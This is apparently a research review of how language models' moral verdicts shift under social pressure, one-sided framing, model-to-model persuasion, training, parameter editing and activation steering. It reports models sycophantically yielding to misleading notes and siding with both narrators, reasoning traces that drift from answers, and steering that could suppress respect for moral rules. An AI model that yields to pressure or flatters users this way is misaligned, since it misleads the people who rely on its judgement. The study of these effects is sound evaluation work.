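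A hypothetical model has high confidence in 1,000 answers and low confidence in another 1,000. When a note contradicts its answers, it gives up 10% of the high-confidence ones and 60% of the low-confidence ones, which is sensible.

If the labels are unrelated to the model's answers, the right answers and the wrong answers each include 500 sure ones and 500 unsure ones. The model changes 35% of both groups, so the ratio of the rate for wrong answers to the rate for right ones is 1. Now suppose the model behaves the same way, but the labels match 90% of its sure answers and 50% of its unsure ones. It then changes 390 of 1,400 right answers (28%) and 310 of 600 wrong ones (52%), and the ratio is 1.85.

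In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, the models' answers seem to have been almost unrelated to the moral labels. Each option was correct for half of the questions, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 47.9% and 53.4%. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, less than the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

The models did not answer the moral questions at random, although Kim and Flanigan suggest that models lack a stable internal reference for such questions. By the paper's counts, at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer to 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions, or 67%. If each model had answered by tossing a coin, that much agreement would be expected on only 18% of the questions. On these 1,349 questions, their answers matched the labels 51% of the time, compared with 78% on the factual questions where they agreed.

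Kim and Flanigan found a moral ratio of 0.94 on the high-agreement questions and took this as evidence that ambiguous items did not cause their result. This finding does not resolve the problem with the labels, which were just as uninformative on those questions.

The models may have shared judgements that the labels do not capture, perhaps because of an error in how the researchers converted the questions to two options. Or they may all have preferred one letter, which would also produce high agreement and 50% accuracy. A letter preference is less likely for GPT-4o, which answered 84.7% of the factual questions correctly in the same format.

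Other results make GPT-4o's score look odd. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese ethics benchmark, reports 94.3% for GPT-4o and 91.4% for GPT-4o-mini on commonsense morality, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Commonsense questions made up a quarter of Kim and Flanigan's moral set. If GPT-4o had scored 90% on those and guessed at random on the rest, it would have scored 60% overall.

The comparison is imperfect because the two tests differ in language and format. ETHICS itself may also partly explain the low scores. A model that Sauter and Schirmer tested on it without worked examples scored 70.8% on commonsense morality and 86.8% on virtue, but 49.7% on deontology and 50.1% on justice. Still, these four scores average 64%, well above any score in Kim and Flanigan's study.

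The moral ratio therefore cannot show whether models distinguish good pressure from bad. They may well not, but testing this requires labels that are meaningful for the models being tested.

### What the experiment does show

When the strongest notes contradicted their moral answers, models gave up those answers in about 37% of cases on average. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o gave up between 10 and 15% of their answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave up between 62 and 68%.

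This isn't quite sycophancy, because the notes did not describe what the user believed. A model that trusts a report of expert agreement may be making a reasonable inference from bad evidence. The models also never saw their earlier answers, so they were not reconsidering a verdict the way a person would after an objection.

Asking for reasoning made most models yield more. When Kim and Flanigan told models to write one or two sentences of logic before answering and to ignore "irrelevant social noise", the average harmful rate on moral questions rose from 37.1% to 50.7%. The rate rose from 13.1% to 34.1% for GPT-4o and from 10.4% to 31.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. The paper's text reports increases in seven of the nine models, but its figures show six. When GPT-4o could reason at length, it gave up 56% of its matching answers after an expert endorsement, compared with about 10% without reasoning.

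Part of the increase may have nothing to do with the notes, because reasoning can change a close verdict by itself, and the paper gives no rate for reasoning without a note. But this effect can hardly explain the result for Llama 3.2 1B, which went from yielding in about 12% of cases to more than 90%. Reasoning that only made its answers random would have changed about half of them.

Kim and Flanigan also had GPT-4o-mini classify 500 reasoning traces in which a model had followed a misleading note. In 82% of the moral traces, the note had affected the argument itself. In one, for example, the model concluded that staying up late to help a boss is morally acceptable because people commonly do it. In 35% of the factual traces, compared with 16% of the moral ones, the model reasoned its way to the right answer but then gave the wrong one. A persuasive trace is therefore poor evidence that a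 model changed its answer on the merits.

### Siding with whoever tells the story

Users can influence a verdict through how they tell the story, without objecting to anything. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts from *Am I the Asshole?* in which the forum had decided that the narrator was not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other party's point of view. The models then had to judge the narrator of each version as either at fault or not at fault.

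On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and September 2025. They call the behaviour *moral sycophancy*, because a model with a consistent view of the quarrel would not clear both parties.

Comparing two versions avoids the problem with labels in Kim and Flanigan's study, because a model's answers can contradict each other whichever party is to blame. The benchmark also scores single replies for emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. *FIGS* (2026) criticises those scores for counting warmth as sycophancy and calls the paired test more direct.

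The paired test has weaknesses too. It gave models no way to answer that nobody was at fault except by clearing both narrators. A model that answered "not at fault" 70% of the time at random would clear both in 49% of pairs, without favouring anyone. The two versions may also describe different events. Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details, and that using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. The exact figures are uncertain because this was a five-week course project, but if the rewritten story leaves out the worst thing the narrator did, clearing both narrators may be reasonable.

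Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by rewriting the posts in the third person, but GPT-4o still cleared both parties in 35% of pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 68%, compared with 67% before. If the verdicts came mainly from a tendency to please the user, this change should have made more difference. Many of the models may instead treat whichever account they are given as true, or avoid blaming the person they are asked about. In any of these cases, a user who has told only her own side gets a misleading verdict.

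Newer models still show the effect. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran 1,000 of the pairs on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used both the public chat interfaces and the programming interfaces (APIs) that researchers usually use to test models.

DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3% of pairs through the API but in only 43.0% through its chat interface. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the chat interface. Sampling noise does not explain such gaps, since three repeated runs in the chat interfaces agreed on 91.4% of pairs.

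Klem and Peters suggest that the Chinese cultural context of DeepSeek's development may partly explain its result. That seems unlikely, because the same company developed both versions. Different standing instructions in the chat interface are a simpler explanation, though the study could not test it. Most of the experiments on moral verdicts used APIs, so the rates they report may be much too high or much too low for ordinary users.

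### Arguments and long conversations

In 2024, researchers began to test whether one model could argue another out of a moral verdict. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) gave eight models 100 of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios. After a model chose an action, a second model tried in a four-turn conversation to convince it to choose the other. The researchers then asked the first model for its verdict again, with the conversation still in the prompt.

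Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed almost half of their choices, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed fewer. The models differed much more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. Longer conversations, of up to ten turns, increased the effect only slightly.

Huang and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 70B try to persuade Claude 3 Haiku in scenarios with an obvious answer. The likelihood of an action changed by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.49 in ambiguous scenarios. This is roughly what a good reasoner would do, since a decent argument should matter more when the considerations are nearly balanced. But Llama always argued against Haiku's first choice and nobody graded its arguments, so the experiment does not show whether better arguments were more persuasive. A model that gave in to any objection in a close case would have produced the same result.

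Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied conversations of up to ten rounds. They used 30 moral dilemmas based on principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*, and 30 requests from a safety dataset that one model would accept and another would refuse. Either the models debated each other from opposite sides or one tried to persuade the other. The table shows how often a model's stated position had changed by the end.

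| Model | After debate | After persuasion with information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4% | 24.4% |

These figures combine the moral dilemmas with the safety requests, so the rates for moral verdicts alone could be higher or lower. They also include any changes that sampling would have caused without a conversation.

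Most of the change in the models' stated positions came early in the conversation, but their actions in related tasks, such as which software tool they chose, kept changing as it went on. So a model may state the same position after round ten as it did after round four, but act differently than it did then.

Geng and colleagues compared five persuasion techniques, which roughly separate giving a model reasons from telling it what other people think. GPT-5 changed its position 72.7% of the time when the persuader offered information, 62.9% when it appealed to social norms and 64.4% when it cited prominent people. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the rates were 27.2%, 22.4% and 15.1%. Claude was therefore noticeably less swayed by the views of prominent people than by information, whereas GPT-5 often changed its position in response to all three. The techniques may overlap, though, since a persuader who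 cites a famous person can also repeat that person's argument.

Models' positions can also change when nobody is trying to persuade them. In a separate test on political questions, such as gun control and access to abortion, the models read long texts by political thinkers and public figures. Grok 4 then changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude 4 Sonnet 18.4% and GPT-5 13.5%. Some of these texts contain serious arguments, so a change is not necessarily a fault. But if someone summarises one thinker's books with a model and then asks it for moral advice, the books may affect the answer without the person realising it.

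### Moral self-correction on instruction

Sometimes a user tells a model to correct itself without giving it the right answer. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) found that sufficiently large models with fine-tuning gave less biased answers when the prompt asked them to avoid stereotypes or discrimination. Those models are long out of date. Because the prompt named the fault to avoid, the result shows that the models could apply a standard on request, but not that they could discover for themselves that a verdict was mistaken.

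Kim and Flanigan later tested a similar instruction, telling their models not to conform to outside opinion unless the evidence supported it. The rate at which misleading notes changed moral answers fell from 37.1% to 16.3%, with a drop in all nine models. The rate for beneficial notes fell almost equally, from 36.8% to 17.2%. Because of the problem with the labels, these results show only that the models changed their moral answers less often. On the factual questions, where the labels are informative, the average ratio of beneficial to misleading changes rose from 1.59 to 1.95, so the instruction seems to have made the models somewhat more selective.

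Cheng and colleagues asked models to be less validating, less indirect and less accepting of the user's framing "when it is appropriate to do so". The models tended to apply the instruction everywhere or nowhere. On posts where the forum had blamed the narrator, GPT-4o went from accepting the narrator's framing 34 percentage points more often than people did to accepting it 43 points less often than they did, but it validated the narrators' feelings even more than before.

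Examples can work better than instructions, but they can have side effects. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) found that Gemma-4 4B, a small model, sided with both narrators in 45.3% of cases. With four chosen examples in the prompt, the rate fell to 26.8%; with four random ones, it was 48.8%. But with the chosen examples, the model also accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2% (by its own scoring). A developer who measured only how often the model sided with both narrators would have missed this increase.

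### How to tell revision from compliance

A model may change its verdict in response to a good reason or to pressure, and its explanation may look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need to vary the quality of the reason while keeping the pressure constant. Paxton, Ungar and Greene did this with people by comparing strong and weak arguments in defence of Julie and Mark.

The experiment could start from a model's own verdict on each case, estimated from many samples, which makes benchmark labels unnecessary. Separate conversations would then each present a different challenge to that verdict, with all the challenges similar in length and tone. The table gives results for two imaginary models.

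| Challenge | Model A changes its verdict | Model B changes its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Please answer again" | 5% | 5% |
| Repeated disagreement without a reason | 8% | 45% |
| Weak argument | 10% | 50% |
| Strong argument | 50% | 52% |

Strong arguments change Model A's verdicts 40 percentage points more often than weak ones do, compared with 2 points for Model B, which shows that only Model A is responding to reasons. A test that used only strong arguments would find the models almost identical. The first row shows how often a verdict changes just because someone asks again, a control that Tamura and colleagues' study of people lacked.

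Researchers have to decide which arguments are strong, and this could reintroduce disputed moral views. New facts are less likely to do this than arguments from theory. In the wedding case, almost everyone would agree that it matters whether the friend had said she wouldn't mind, and that the colour of the invitation doesn't matter. Researchers should also add facts that count against the user, such as a promise to give a speech, because a model that accepts every excuse but ignores the broken promise is still siding with the user.

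The same design could test how models respond to reports of disagreement. A model should revise its judgement more when the people who disagree are ten who judged the case separately than when they are ten who repeat one friend's opinion, and more when they have heard both sides than when they have heard only one. Kim and Flanigan's ratio could also be useful here, on cases that have well-supported answers but that models often get wrong. It would not work on very easy cases, because models would give too few wrong answers to correct.

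Finally, the conversation should continue after the verdict has changed. If the model changed its verdict because the friend had given permission, it should also take similar permission into account when judging a missed birthday. It should keep its new verdict if the user says "I don't agree" again, and drop it if she admits that the friend never gave permission.

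## Changing a model's verdicts by training, editing and steering

Unlike a user in a conversation, developers and researchers can change a model's verdicts for everyone who uses it. They can train it on many examples, which adjusts its parameters broadly, or edit the few parameters that seem to store one judgement. They can also steer the model by altering its internal calculations while it answers, without changing its parameters. Training can also change verdicts by accident. For example, fine-tuning for chat apparently gave Llama 3.1 an omission bias.

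### Training a model on its own arguments

Software cannot check a moral verdict, so developers who want to train a model on moral questions need another source of reward. In work published in October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-4 4B by rewarding good arguments, hoping that learning to argue better would also improve its verdicts.

The dilemmas came from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model wrote each conflict as logical formulas, and a solver confirmed that in 156 of them a person could fulfil either duty but not both. Gemma had to resolve each dilemma five times, each time from the standpoint of a different ethical theory. The training had five steps for each of these tasks.

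1. The model writes eight answers.
2. The same model compares every pair of answers in both orders and picks the better argument. If its choice changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
3. A formula turns the wins, losses and ties into a strength for each answer. Subtracting a penalty for being longer than the group's average gives the reward *r*.
4. The software compares each answer's reward with the average of the other seven:

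$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

5. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more probable and answers with a negative *A* less probable.

An answer with a reward of 1.1 in a group where the others average 0.4 has an *A* of 0.7, so the model becomes more likely to write similar answers. The reward depends on which argument the model prefers, and the procedure doesn't check whether the recommendation is right.

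The table compares the trained model with the original one, and with the original one when its prompt contained four chosen examples.

| | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Gives hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with both narrators of a quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
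| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

The flips were measured on ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, and the next three rows use posts from the ELEPHANT benchmark. Training halved the flips and removed most of the hedging, but the model sided with the narrator about as often as before.

The four examples did better on both flips and siding with the narrator. However, the researchers used a different set for each test, so no single prompt achieved both. The examples for MoralChoice also made the model call 32 of 587 clear cases irresolvable, up from 5. Even four randomly chosen examples reduced flips to 4.3%, so a low flip rate is evidently easy to get.

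The fall in fable accuracy is harder to interpret, because finding the moral of a fable tests reading at least as much as moral judgement. The level of framing acceptance is also uncertain, because the models scored their own replies. When a larger model scored them instead, the rates were 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. Both sets of scores showed an increase, but the researchers trained each version of the model only once, so another run might give a different result.

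### Why the reward taught decisiveness

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared the model's answers from its first and second passes through the dilemmas. In the second pass, "must" and "should" were more common, and "because" and "though" were rarer. Of the 101 features of style and layout they measured, "must" and "should" were the most strongly linked with a high reward.

The task and the judging criteria probably explain much of this. The prompt asked for a clear recommendation, and one criterion was whether an argument helps to resolve the issue. An answer that ends with what someone must do looks more like a resolution than one that weighs both duties and stays tentative. Length also explains some of the change. The answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words, and adjusting for this reduces the rise in "must" and "should" from 1.01 standard deviations to 0.26.

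The style changed in much the same way under all five ethical theories, so the model had learned to commit to a verdict rather than to favour one theory. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that this also explains why it accepted more of what users told it, since reaching a verdict requires premises and the user's are the easiest to find. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the results for the four examples, which made the model both the most direct and far more accepting of the user's framing.

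The new consistency did not extend to other tasks. When the trained model had to judge which of two human-written arguments was better, its choice changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

Training also changed how the reasoning trace related to the answer. The researchers rewarded only the visible answer, to avoid putting pressure on the trace. The traces still shrank from 392 words to 265, and the overlap in vocabulary between trace and answer fell by 35%. Shared vocabulary is a crude measure, but the drop is a reason to be more careful about treating the trace as an account of how the model reached its verdict.

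### Rewriting one stored judgement

Researchers developed model editing to correct facts, such as the city where a model places the Eiffel Tower. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested whether it also works on moral judgements. They did the research in 2024, mainly on GPT2-XL, a 2019 model far weaker than any current assistant.

Each edit consists of an action, a linking verb and a judgement. For example, a model might complete "Cheating on an exam illustrates" with "dishonesty", and the edit should change the completion to "creativity". Ripa and Davies used GPT-4 to write more than 1,200 such edits and asked for unconventional new judgements to make the test harder.

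One of the methods, ROME, changes a single matrix of parameters, *W*. When the model reads "cheating on an exam", its earlier layers turn the phrase into a list of numbers, *k*. The matrix turns *k* into another list, *Wk*, which makes "dishonesty" likely to follow. ROME finds a list *v\** that would make "creativity" likely and changes the matrix so that *k* leads to *v\**. In its simplest form, the change is

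$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives exactly *v\**. For any other input *q*, the output changes by

$$(v^* - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top q}{k^\top k}$$

so an input that has nothing in common with *k* gives the same output as before, and one for which the fraction is one half gets half the change. (ROME's full formula also takes account of the inputs the matrix usually receives.)

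Ripa and Davies compared ROME with four other methods. LoRA trains small extra matrices and leaves the original ones unchanged. SERAC stores the edits separately and sends matching questions to a second model. IKE puts examples of the edit in the prompt. The fourth method is ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. The scores measure how often the new judgement became the model's first choice, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

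| Method | Original wording | Reworded action | Reworded verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

ROME's low score for reworded actions is expected from the formula, because a rewording such as "bending the rules during an exam" produces a different *k*. Someone who had really changed their mind about cheating would not return to the old view when cheating was described differently. ROME did somewhat better on the larger Llama 2 7B, scoring 0.47 for reworded actions on a smaller set of edits, compared with 0.30 for GPT2-XL on the same set.

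The edits seemed to have little effect on other cases. After an edit about shoplifting, for instance, the model completed sentences about fraud and tax evasion. Across all methods, the relevant probabilities changed by an average of 0.0027 or less. But this measure can miss a large relative change in the probability of an unlikely phrase. If the probability of "criminal activity" falls from 0.002 to 0.0002, the model is ten times less likely to say it, but the measured change is only 0.0018. Ripa and Davies acknowledge that their test of side effects is limited.

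It is also unclear how many of these edits changed a moral verdict. Cheating can be both creative and wrong, and the study did not test whether the edited model would advise a student to cheat. For care ethics and virtue ethics, the conventional judgement was only slightly more probable than the new one before editing, so the model may have had no firm judgement to change.

Ripa and Davies take LoRA's success as a sign that models store moral reasoning less locally than facts. Their experiment gives little support for this, because they did not edit facts under the same conditions.

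### Steering a model's sensitivity to context

While a model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called its activations. Steering adds another list of numbers, a steering vector, to these activations. Sauter and Schirmer used steering on Llama 3.1 8B to control how strongly the model responds when a scenario stresses the benefits of breaking a rule, describes suffering vividly or involves someone close. They found a steering vector for each of these and applied it in four steps.

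1. Give the model an original scenario, such as the one with the hostages, and then the changed version with "your family". Record the activations of the last token in one of the middle layers.
2. Subtract the first list from the second. The difference *u* should contain mostly the effect of the change, because the rest of the scenario is the same.
3. Average the differences over 106 scenarios, with a weight *w* for how much the change raised the probability of breaking the rule. A scenario where it did not rise gets a weight of zero.
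4. When the model reads a new scenario, add the average to the activations of every token, multiplied by a strength α, and rescale the result to its original length.

In symbols, with *h* for the activations before steering,

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i u_i}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha s$$

A positive α should make the model more sensitive to the change, and a negative α less sensitive. Sauter and Schirmer tested strengths from −5 to 5 on 32 scenarios they had not used to find the directions. The table gives the shift in the likelihood of breaking the rule, calculated from the lines they fitted to their results.

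| | Strength −5 | No steering | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | −0.02 | +0.09 | +0.20 |
| Suffering | −0.11 | +0.02 | +0.15 |
| Close ties | −0.03 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Steering clearly changed the verdicts, but it is questionable whether it controlled *sensitivity*. All these shifts are measured from the original scenario without steering. As a control, Sauter and Schirmer also steered the original scenarios, which contained no added benefits, screams or relatives. Even in these, the model became more willing to break the rule at almost the same rate (0.025 per unit of steering strength for benefits, compared with 0.022 in the changed scenarios).

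Steering every conversation would therefore move both verdicts together. By the fitted lines, stressing the benefits would still make rule-breaking 8 to 11 percentage points more likely at any strength between −5 and 5. The direction seems to work mainly as a general push towards or away from breaking rules, as expected, since the weights in step 3 favour scenarios where the model became more willing to break a rule.

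System prompts, such as an instruction to treat everyone as having equal standing regardless of family ties, were a reasonable alternative. At full strength, steering increased the shifts more than the prompts did for all three kinds of change, but a prompt reduced the response to benefits more than steering did. Prompts are also harder to adjust by degrees because they have no strength setting.

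Sauter and Schirmer describe the damage to the model's other abilities as moderate, at 1 to 3 percentage points on general benchmarks. Some losses on the ETHICS benchmark were larger than the average. Steering against vivid suffering at full strength reduced the model's score on commonsense morality from 70.8% to 58.6%. Damage would have been hard to detect on the deontology and justice parts, because the model scored no better than chance on them even without steering.

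### What a steering vector carries with it

A steering vector named after one concept may also contain others. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested this with Kantian and utilitarian reasoning in three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. They built each vector from the difference between a model's activations when told to apply one theory and its activations when given a neutral instruction. Another model then scored how far each answer applied each theory, on a scale from 0 to 1.

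Asking for a theory in the prompt raised the score for that theory and lowered the score for its rival, by 0.75 to 1 point in total. The vectors moved both scores in the same direction. At the strongest setting of the main experiment, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors differed by at most a few hundredths of a point on either score. Sometimes the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers.

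The reason is visible in how the vectors are made up. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part and a specific part:

$$v_K = s + d \qquad\qquad v_U = s - d$$

If the shared part *s* has a length of 4 and the specific part *d* a length of 1, and they are at right angles, *d* accounts for 1/17, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length. In the three models, the specific part accounted for 5 to 8%. The shared part resembled the effect of asking a model to apply an ethical theory without saying which one. The method can separate concepts, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did move answers in opposite directions.

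This casts some doubt on the labels in Sauter and Schirmer's study too. One check would be to steer the family scenarios with the vector for suffering. If it worked equally well, the vector for close ties would have little to do with families. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found a similar overlap in 14 models, where adding a direction for approval or disapproval shifted both moral and non-moral evaluations. Steering a model to condemn fewer acts might therefore also change its evaluations of things unrelated to morality.

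Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, tried to control the mixture more precisely. They looked for the layers where utilitarian and deontological processing separate, and found a direction in the activations for each. A user chooses weights, such as 80% utilitarian and 20% deontological, and the software makes the smallest change to the activations that produces this ratio along the two directions. In three older models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA 2 7B, the answers followed the chosen weights fairly reliably.

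The main test was whether the model was more likely to write "utilitarianism" or "deontology" after "From a", so it measures which theory an answer names. Xu and Sun gave credit only when an answer applied a theory, which may be why their results look much less favourable to steering.

### By what standard a new verdict is better

Whether changing a verdict improves it depends on the standard used. One standard De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used was whether a model gives the same verdict when the options are swapped. A model can be consistently wrong, so they added other tests, but these make their own assumptions. ELEPHANT counts accepting the user's framing as a failure, although the user may have described the situation correctly. The fable test allows only one moral per fable.

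Ripa and Davies, and Yuan and colleagues, counted a change as successful if the model did what the experimenter or user had chosen. They did not assess whether the choice was good, and in *CounterMoral* a perfect score means that the model now associates cheating with creativity. Ripa and Davies argue that a method able to move a model away from conventional judgements should also be able to make the changes people want. That is reasonable, but such a method can also make a model worse. Sauter and Schirmer warn that anyone with access to a model's activations could use steering to suppress its respect for moral rules.

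Agreement with people's moral judgements is another possible standard. Sauter and Schirmer measured how much people respond to suffering, benefits and close ties, but they do not recommend those responses as a target for models. Their participants were a narrow group, and favouring one's own relatives may be a bias that a model should not copy.

They consider three other policies for moral dilemmas. A model could refuse to answer, but users can often get around a refusal by rewording the request. It could follow fixed rules whatever the context. This would suit a legal system that must treat similar cases alike, but the model might overlook the difference between a routine act and an emergency. Or it could respond to context much as people do, which might suit a personal assistant but would require someone to decide which people it should resemble.

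If users could set the standard, a model would not have to give everyone the same answer. Sauter and Schirmer think this is feasible for institutions that already have written policies, but unrealistic for individuals, who cannot be expected to spell out a whole moral outlook before asking for advice. Most people would get whatever standard the developer chose.
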